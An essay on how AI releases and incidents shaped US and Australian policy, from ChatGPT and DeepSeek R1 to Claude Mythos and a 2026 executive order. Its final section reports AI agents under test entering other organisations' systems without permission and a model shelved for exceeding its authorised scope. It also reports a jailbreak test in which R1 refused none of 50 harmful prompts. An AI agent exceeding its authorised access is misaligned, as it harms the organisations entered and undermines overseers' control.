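OpenAI surprised politicians when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and senators from both parties later discussed licensing AI developers. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised politicians again when it released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but this time those in Washington talked mostly about beating China.

### How focusing events work

Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a "focusing event", a term John Kingdon coined in a 1984 book on how issues reach the American government's agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes the three "streams" in his theory: problems that compete for officials' attention, policies already worked out, and politics, including who governs and what officials think the public mood is. An event can draw attention to a problem, but policy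 is likely to change only if a proposal is ready and politicians are willing to act while people are still paying attention.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 met those conditions and ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. School shootings attract at least as much attention but seldom change policy, because rival groups promote many competing explanations and remedies.

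The theory gives rough expectations about timing. The window of opportunity is short and closes as the public and the media lose interest or start to notice what the proposed solutions would cost. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who made Kingdon's idea easier to measure, looks for an event's effects in the two years after it. Because the window is short, people with a finished proposal have a large advantage. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that many provisions of the Patriot Act, passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks, had been on the political right's wish list for years.

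Critics of existing arrangements usually gain when a problem draws attention, because the attention tends to be negative. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event. For example, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and oil companies less often. But after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, nuclear companies went to Congress and presented the accident as a success, on the grounds that their backup systems had worked.

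A product launch does not fit this theory neatly. Birkland's focusing events are sudden, rare, and either harmful or a sign of harm to come, and the main actors cannot plan them for their own advantage. OpenAI chose when to release ChatGPT, and the release caused no immediate injury. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, still treat the launch as a focusing event, because technology companies stage launches to attract attention and shape opinions of a product. If a launch does this successfully, the company may gain more than its critics. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, argue that ChatGPT helped concentrate power further in the largest technology companies.

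### What followed ChatGPT

Members of Congress introduced 181 bills on AI in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14. Many of the new state laws dealt with matters such as privacy, deepfakes and police use of AI.

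Scientists and executives warned of catastrophe before most politicians did. In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. The proposal lacked political support. At a Senate hearing that July, Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush.

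The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, released on 30 May, had the opposite weakness, because it gave legislators nothing to vote on.

President Biden acted first, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. His Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so he did not need a vote in Congress. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered large general-purpose models that could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

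A developer had to tell the government about its training plans, its protection of model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. Until officials wrote a better rule, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The smallest cluster that counted had a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, so it would need at least 11 or 12 days to reach the main threshold.

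The order imposed a reporting duty but did not require models to pass a test before release. This was much weaker than the licensing Sam Altman had suggested to senators that May.

The order took 11 months, which fits the expectation that changes come within two years. Its reliance on existing powers also made it easy to revoke, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. But the threshold of 10^26 remains in California's SB 53 and other laws and bills.

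People who worried about catastrophic risk had hoped for much more regulation. Two years after ChatGPT's release, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. Leicht (2024) wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window was starting to look "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". AI companies had also become less enthusiastic about regulation. They had spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation", according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*.

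### What the Senate took for granted

Altman's testimony opened a series of six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) grouped statements from the roughly 15 hours of testimony into themes. Witnesses from the technology industry were the largest group, and Leach found three beliefs that these witnesses often expressed and senators then adopted.

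One claim was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not. At the July hearing, Blumenthal listed "curing cancer" among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

Participants also assumed that nobody could stop AI. William Dally of Nvidia said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Someone who believes this will see little point in a pause, however dangerous the technology may be.

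The last belief, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies' success serves American values. In May 2023, 20 months before DeepSeek released R1, Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party rule and wanted AI that would strengthen open societies instead.

Leach gives examples of each belief but does not measure how common they were. The paper also overstates how far they limited the senators. It says neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slowed development. But Altman had proposed licensing, which can delay a release, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework calling for advanced models to be licensed. The senators' belief that AI was inevitable seems to have ruled out a pause but left room for quite strict rules.

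### A survey before and after

Hatz and colleagues have better evidence of a change in opinion. They surveyed elected officials of American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release, and again in spring 2023. The nonprofit CivicPulse drew random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents, and 524 officials completed the first survey and 504 the second. The officials rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government."

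| Agreed or strongly agreed | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points | −16 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain the overall rise. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans, so the rise cannot come from a larger share of Democrats. The narrowing of the party gap is less certain, because the difference between the two parties' changes was not statistically significant in the researchers' model.

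Officials did not become significantly more supportive of any particular policy, such as stronger antitrust law or rules to make deployed systems safe. The survey had no questions about frontier models, so an official who agreed in 2023 that government should regulate AI may have been thinking of school essays, faked videos or human extinction. Local officials do not vote on federal law, although some influence state policy.

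Comparing two surveys cannot separate ChatGPT's effect on the 18-point rise from the effects of other events in between. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion also spread during that time, followed by GPT-4 and the pause letter. Altman's testimony and the extinction statement both came in May 2023, when the second survey was starting or already under way. Officials may have reacted to the technology itself or to famous people who said it was dangerous. Support might also have been rising before 2022, but we can't tell from two surveys. Hatz and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other influences.

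The surveys also reached different people, which can make it look as if opinions changed when they didn't. Rauchfleisch and colleagues analyzed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months and found that the tone became more critical mainly because skeptics joined the conversation later, and seldom because early enthusiasts changed their minds. If 80 of 100 people discussing a product like it, and another 100 join of whom only 40 like it, approval falls from 80% to 60% without anyone changing their opinion.

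Random sampling makes the officials' survey much less vulnerable to this than a collection of tweets, but officials still chose whether to answer. Researchers could have learned more by questioning the same officials several times, starting well before the launch.

### DeepSeek's R1

R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek said that the final training run of V3, the model R1 was based on, had cost about $5.6 million, a figure that left out earlier research. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had thought.

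Opponents of regulation began using R1 as an argument within days of its release. Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January. The next day David Sacks wrote that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies". Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. In a March submission, OpenAI cited DeepSeek and asked the White House to override state laws on frontier models.

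Sacks's argument was weak. Biden's order required reports, which take little time, and Sacks named no model that the order had delayed. Andreessen's comparison to Sputnik does not clearly favor less government either, since the United States responded to the launch by founding NASA.

Supporters of export controls drew a different conclusion from the same model. In an essay at the end of January, Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low cost was roughly in line with the industry's usual progress, and that limits on chip sales now mattered even more. Hawley introduced a bill on 29 January to cut off American AI research and trade from China. On 3 February he and Elizabeth Warren, who disagree on most issues, urged Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, to tighten the controls.

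Critics answered that R1 proved the export controls had failed. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules of 2022 and which Washington banned a year later. Supporters of the controls could say this showed the rules had been too loose, while critics could say that a capable company will manage with whatever chips it can get. In April the administration restricted sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, possibly in part because of R1, but in July it agreed to allow them again.

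Safety advocates found two dangers in R1. On 29 January Yoshua Bengio warned that a closer race would tempt companies to give safety less attention. Two days later researchers at Cisco reported that R1 had refused none of the 50 harmful prompts they tried. Because people could download the model, they could remove any safeguards DeepSeek added later. But these arguments had little effect on the new administration, and within two weeks, in Paris, Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation.

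The fastest official response to DeepSeek concerned privacy and espionage. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, and a week later two House members, one from each party, proposed the same for federal devices. As Kingdon's theory would suggest, officials reused a measure they already had, the device ban they had applied to TikTok, though it did nothing about catastrophic risk.

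Few prominent people seem to have changed their minds because of R1. Before its release, Sacks and Andreessen opposed AI rules, Amodei supported export controls, and Bengio feared a race. Each then used R1 as a further argument for his position.

### What gives a launch its direction

Birkland argues that a large event becomes a symbol, which people interpret to suit their goals. This is easier when nobody has been hurt. An oil spill kills birds and has an obvious culprit, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 only showed what a machine could do. People had to decide whether that was a danger, a product or a challenge from a rival.

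The developer's nationality probably mattered a great deal. Congress can regulate an American company that makes a breakthrough and summon its chief executive. It has much less power over a Chinese developer, so its members turned to what they could control, such as chip exports, government devices and the rules on American competitors. The senators had also feared Chinese AI in 2023, so many politicians had an interpretation of R1 ready before it existed.

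The party in power also mattered. Democrats held the White House and the Senate when ChatGPT appeared, while R1 came out on the day Trump took office with a promise to remove AI rules. The developer's country and the party in power both changed between the two launches, so these cases cannot show which had more influence.

R1 could also have started an argument, largely unrelated to China, about whether the reporting threshold in Biden's order was too high. DeepSeek trained the model with about a twenty-fifth of the computation at which the order required reports. If an American startup had released the same model a year earlier, the order's main reporting duty would not have applied to it, and senators might have questioned the threshold.

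## What did Claude Mythos change in Washington?

DeepSeek's R1 gave most politicians in Washington another argument for what they already believed. Claude Mythos Preview was harder to fit into the Trump administration's views, because an American company was holding back its own product. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Eight weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release, twelve days after he had refused to sign a nearly identical text.

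### From the announcement to the testing agreements

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and some of the flaws it found had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic did not plan to release the preview publicly. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems first.

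Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in finance leaders three days after the announcement to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* Vice President Vance, who had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris the year before, held a call in April with the heads of the largest AI companies. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) reports that a White House briefing had alarmed him, and that he feared local governments could not handle attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. He told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

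Vance's concern may have begun before the announcement. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) relays a CNBC report that he and Bessent had questioned several of the same executives a week earlier. This was probably a separate call, since the participant lists differ. Mythos may still have prompted his concern, because Anthropic was already discussing the model with officials when it made the announcement.

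On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and wanted more government access to Mythos. But the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to give the model to about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the companies and the government. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint."

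Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. GZERO Media points out that Anthropic had no obligation to hold Mythos back. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but Kahn found that the government did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to it.

On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order on reviews of new models. The next day the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Under the agreements, the companies may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's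 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026).

The agreements were less new than their timing suggested. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in August 2024, under President Biden, and that the center had since renegotiated them to suit the new administration.

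### The signing that Trump called off

Officials disagreed in public about how strict the order would be. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, compared the planned process to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs. Wiles answered on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." As of 8 May, the draft did not require government approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026).

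Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday 21 May with technology executives beside him. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, all spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump postponed the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker," The Washington Times (2026) reported. A person familiar with the decision told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted."

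Earlier that week Sacks had reportedly said he would not oppose the scheme. Kahn, citing Politico, writes that Sacks then told Trump the reviews could work as licensing in practice, and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Politico also reported another reason for the cancellation: some chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies.

Trump's public reason was the US lead over China. GZERO Media cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that Chinese language models trailed American ones by about seven months. If a company gave the government the full 90 days after finishing a model, its release would be delayed by three months, a large part of that lead. But a company could run the review alongside its own tests, keep training its next model during the review, or decline to take part.

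Trump signed the order after some commentators had thought it was dead. Only four days earlier, on 29 May, Lee had written that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold." According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that their models would keep getting more powerful, so it could not put off an order forever. Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, revived the text. Trump approved it on the night of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it in private the next day. Lee was still right that Mythos had not led the administration to adopt binding rules.

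### The draft and the signed order

The signed text of Executive Order 14409 is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and the full May draft is in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The two texts differ very little.

| Subject | May draft | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | "for a period of up to 90 days" before release to "other trusted partners" | "for a period of up to 30 days", otherwise the same |
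| Who decides which models are covered | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials | The same |
| Basis for the decision | A classified process to assess "advanced cyber capabilities" | The same |
| Commerce Department's role in designing the scheme | Consultation with the head of its standards institute | Consultation with the Secretary of Commerce, through the head of that institute |
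| Developers' participation | "a voluntary framework" | The same |
| Licensing | No authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" | The same |

Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying new models, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. But the longer and shorter periods are both maximums in a voluntary scheme, and a company could have offered one week under either text. The change mainly reduces how much time officials can expect companies to offer.

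The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "trusted partners," whom the government and the developer choose together to protect critical infrastructure. WIRED instead described the 30 days as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

The order also defines a "covered frontier model" by what the model can do and sets no compute threshold. It could therefore cover a model like R1, which fell well below the threshold in Biden's order. But the criteria are classified, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that developers may therefore not know in advance whether a model qualifies. Developers can ask the government, but outsiders cannot check whether the criteria are sensible.

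The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, with the clause on licensing. The clause was already in the draft that Sacks helped to stop, so if they won it, they did so before then. It also protects companies less than it seems to, because it states only that this section of the order does not authorize licensing. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a later president could sign a different order. Ropes & Gray adds that a voluntary scheme can become a practical requirement once most companies have joined.

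John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked Insurance Journal what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early. Officials could use it to search for flaws in important software, as the NSA was already doing with Mythos. By Anthropic's count, Mythos found 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software in two months. At that rate, a 30-day review would find about 3,000, which would still need to be repaired. Under the order, a new clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates repairs, and companies take part voluntarily.

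### Economic and security officials

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* describes the internal dispute as one between economic and technology officials, who feared delays to new products, and security officials, who feared a major cyberattack. Some officials did not fit this division. Hassett, an economic adviser, made the comparison with drug approval, the strictest model any official suggested in public. Bessent led much of the response to Mythos even though the Treasury is an economic department, perhaps because banks were among the obvious targets.

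Departments also competed over who would test the models. Kahn cites a *Washington Post* report that the Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job. The center already had agreements with developers, but its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information about threats. Ramkumar and colleagues report that Cairncross's efforts to control the response annoyed officials who wanted more say.

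The security agencies won the most important power, since the NSA's director decides which models are covered. Bessent's Treasury Department got the clearinghouse, although a technology industry source had asked Axios what expertise the department had in finding software flaws. The Commerce Secretary gained only the right to be consulted. The order does not mention the center by name or end its agreements, so a developer may now deal with two voluntary testing schemes, one of them classified.

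### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

While some officials sought access to Mythos, others tried to stop the government from using any Anthropic product. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose," but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and wrote that his administration "will not do business with them again!", according to CP24's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026). The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

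A federal judge blocked the ban on Anthropic on 26 March, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), but by 9 April an appeals court had allowed the Pentagon to keep excluding the company during the litigation. That ruling came within two days of Anthropic announcing Claude Mythos, a model that officials badly wanted. Platformer describes one group of officials phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another tried to give agencies more access to them. At the end of April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still telling Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran the company.

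The dispute made it harder to judge the White House's motives. Officials gave plausible security reasons for opposing wider access to Mythos, but they treated GPT-5.5 more leniently, so the dispute may have played a part. It may also make the new scheme less voluntary in practice. Under the order, the NSA decides whether an unreleased model is covered, and the NSA belongs to the department that was fighting Anthropic in court. Companies that have seen the department punish a supplier over contract terms may hesitate to refuse its requests.

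Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that this way of "regulating by contract" gives great power to the agency that negotiates the contract. Anthropic nevertheless welcomed the order as "an important step."

### Reversal, adjustment or acceleration

Platformer wrote in early May that officials were taking up safety concerns they had sneered at a year before. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation described "a fundamental shift in how the federal government is thinking about its role." After the signing, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order a "notable departure." Vance's change of tone and the pressure on Anthropic over access both support the view that Washington's approach has shifted.

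However, Trump's order only invites developers to share their models, while Biden's had required the largest developers to report their safety tests. The administration also kept opposing state AI laws. A month after Trump signed the order, the Federal Trade Commission proposed its policy statement on overriding them.

The order's text fits better with a narrow adjustment to one kind of risk. Officials judge models only by their "advanced cyber capabilities," so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order does not address loss of control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents the order as a continuation of earlier policy, alongside the 2025 Action Plan and the order against state laws. The order's wording supports that description, though any administration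 has an interest in describing change as continuity. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models.

But officials had already persuaded a company to delay giving its model to selected customers, which is more intrusive than anything in the order.

A source told Axios that the administration had been working on an AI security framework before Mythos appeared. Insurance Journal likewise reports that Mythos led officials to accelerate existing efforts. This is plausible, since the Action Plan had called for testing in partnership with developers nine months earlier. But under the framework the source described, the Pentagon would have tested AI systems that federal, state and local governments use. This is evidence of an earlier plan to test the government's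 own software, but it gives little indication of whether officials already intended to review commercial models before release.

Mythos probably turned a modest plan for government systems into a voluntary review of commercial systems, limited to cyberattacks. It also weakened Sacks. He stopped the order in May, but the senior officials worried about Mythos brought it back in less than two weeks with one important number changed. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vance, concluded that Sacks had "lost the war" despite winning the battle over timing.

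### Congress and rival companies

On 22 April the House Homeland Security Committee helped hold a closed-door briefing for members of Congress on how people could use AI models to build weapons or launch cyberattacks, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The 35 House members who wrote to Cairncross on 13 May asked for a voluntary arrangement that would give vetted defenders early access. The order's provision for trusted partners closely resembles their request, but they may have had little influence on it because the order was already being drafted.

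Obernolte and Trahan's (2026) draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is time-stamped the morning of 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. They released it two days later, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The draft went much further than Trump did, since it would have required safety plans and outside audits. A bill of that scope takes a long time to write, and the matching dates are not evidence that Mythos prompted it.

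Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans." *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought it did too much. He called the voluntary label a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials might come to influence what models say as well as how secure they are.

Trump's supporters were also divided. In the week of the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged him to test and approve powerful models before release, which would amount to licensing. A Future of Life Institute poll published on 22 May found that 87% of Republican voters favored letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the order falls far short of what those voters said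 they wanted.

OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the May draft. OpenAI had consulted the White House before previewing its most advanced cyber model, and limited access to that model as Anthropic had done with Mythos. The order would have formalized much of what both companies were already doing. Musk and Zuckerberg, who lobbied against it, had not yet had to restrict a model in this way. But Musk's xAI had agreed to the Commerce Department's voluntary tests two weeks earlier, so he evidently did not object to all government testing. He may have objected to the 90 days or the NSA's role, or shared Sacks's fear that the scheme would become compulsory.

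### After the signing

The order gave officials until 2 July to set up the clearinghouse and issue new security directives to civilian agencies. The classified tests and the voluntary framework were due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order does not require anyone to publish the framework or a list of covered models, so outsiders can't easily tell how fully the agencies carried it out. In July Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described Washington's AI policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules," Fortune reported.

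On the day Trump signed, Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos to 150 more organizations, about twice the expansion that the White House had opposed in April. By October the company was inviting security professionals to apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

The accord that the administration signed with technology executives in September was also voluntary. WIRED reports that talks with China about a similar framework had been on hold until the administration settled its own policy, and that the order allowed Bessent to explore them. He led the American side when the two governments held talks on AI in September.

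## What did the agent break-ins of 2026 change?

Starting in July 2026, the public learned that AI agents under test or in training had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. That month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic's agents also hacked other organizations and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, MeriTalk (2026) reports. The known damage is small. OpenAI said the agent that entered the Medicare portal had seen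 no personal health records, and Albanese called the direct effects minor.

On 3 September, the sponsors of three state frontier AI laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that the incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all." Their laws had passed before most of the break-ins became public. Companies, Congress, the White House and the Australian government had been less supportive of such regulation, and most of them changed their public statements before they changed what they would require.

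### What the companies asked for

On 28 July, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir made that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day the total had passed 1,200, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

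The employees asked only for the means to slow down, so the letter commits nobody to a pause. It is also weak evidence that the break-ins changed anyone's mind, because it opens with the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, a danger Anthropic had already raised on 4 June.

OpenAI changed the kind of policy it favored more than any other company did. In March 2025 it had asked for a voluntary partnership that would shield it from state laws. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. But a national law could still override stricter state laws, so OpenAI did not have to give up its earlier request for protection from them.

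Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", three days later. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but did not name a specific policy measure.

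Anthropic had favored binding rules before the break-ins. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports, and to engage at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of them. The September promise of on-site evaluators added to this proposal, because an evaluator working inside the company can see more than one who reads a finished report. But a promise is weaker than the legal duty Anthropic had already asked for.

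Mark Zuckerberg changed his position least. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that AI companies did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His chief scientist had signed the employees' letter seven weeks earlier.

In October OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would accept a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said society's representatives should decide more "so we are not making all these decisions", according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Both companies were awaiting clearance for large Australian data centers whose main customers they plan to be, so they had a reason to be agreeable. The duty was also fairly light. California already requires them to report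 some incidents, though its law would probably not cover most of these break-ins.

### Does a slowdown serve the companies?

Critics suspect that a company asks for a slowdown when it is ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's June report, which called on the leading laboratories to slow or temporarily pause, came days after the company had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing could mean that Anthropic wanted to protect a lead before the share sale. It could equally count against that theory, since investors in a fast-growing company don't usually want it to stop growing.

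A pause protects a company's lead only if its rivals pause too. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both progress at the same speed. If the leader pauses alone for three months, its lead shrinks to three. If everyone pauses, the lead stays at six months, and the leader also saves three months of spending on the race. A selfish leader would therefore ask for a pause that binds everyone and avoid pausing alone. The letter and two of Amodei's three steps are about collective action, which fits both the critics' suspicion and the view that a pause by one company does little good while others carry on.

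At a hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley accused the AI companies of seeking an antitrust exemption, permission to collaborate, and a role in drafting the regulations. "No to them colluding any further," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Competitors who agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel, whatever their reasons. A real agreement to slow down might need some protection from antitrust law, but companies could use the same protection to hide an agreement to keep prices up. Congress could reduce that danger by giving a public body, not the companies, the power to set the pace.

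The companies' defenders can point out that OpenAI held back some of its own work voluntarily. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios. In September it paused training of its latest models again, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, in the same week.

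OpenAI also told the Australian inquiry that the share of its computing power devoted to alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". Information Age reports that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for other incidents. Over a full year that would come to about $180 million, a modest sum for a company of OpenAI's size and probably far less than the shelved release cost it.

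These costs make it hard to dismiss the warnings as pure marketing. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI wants rules for the public's sake, because it has its own reasons to prevent its agents from hacking strangers again. Not every developer has offered to pay. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

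### Congress turns to liability

Hawley's hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He complained that executives described their products as nearly out of control but would not take responsibility for what the products did.

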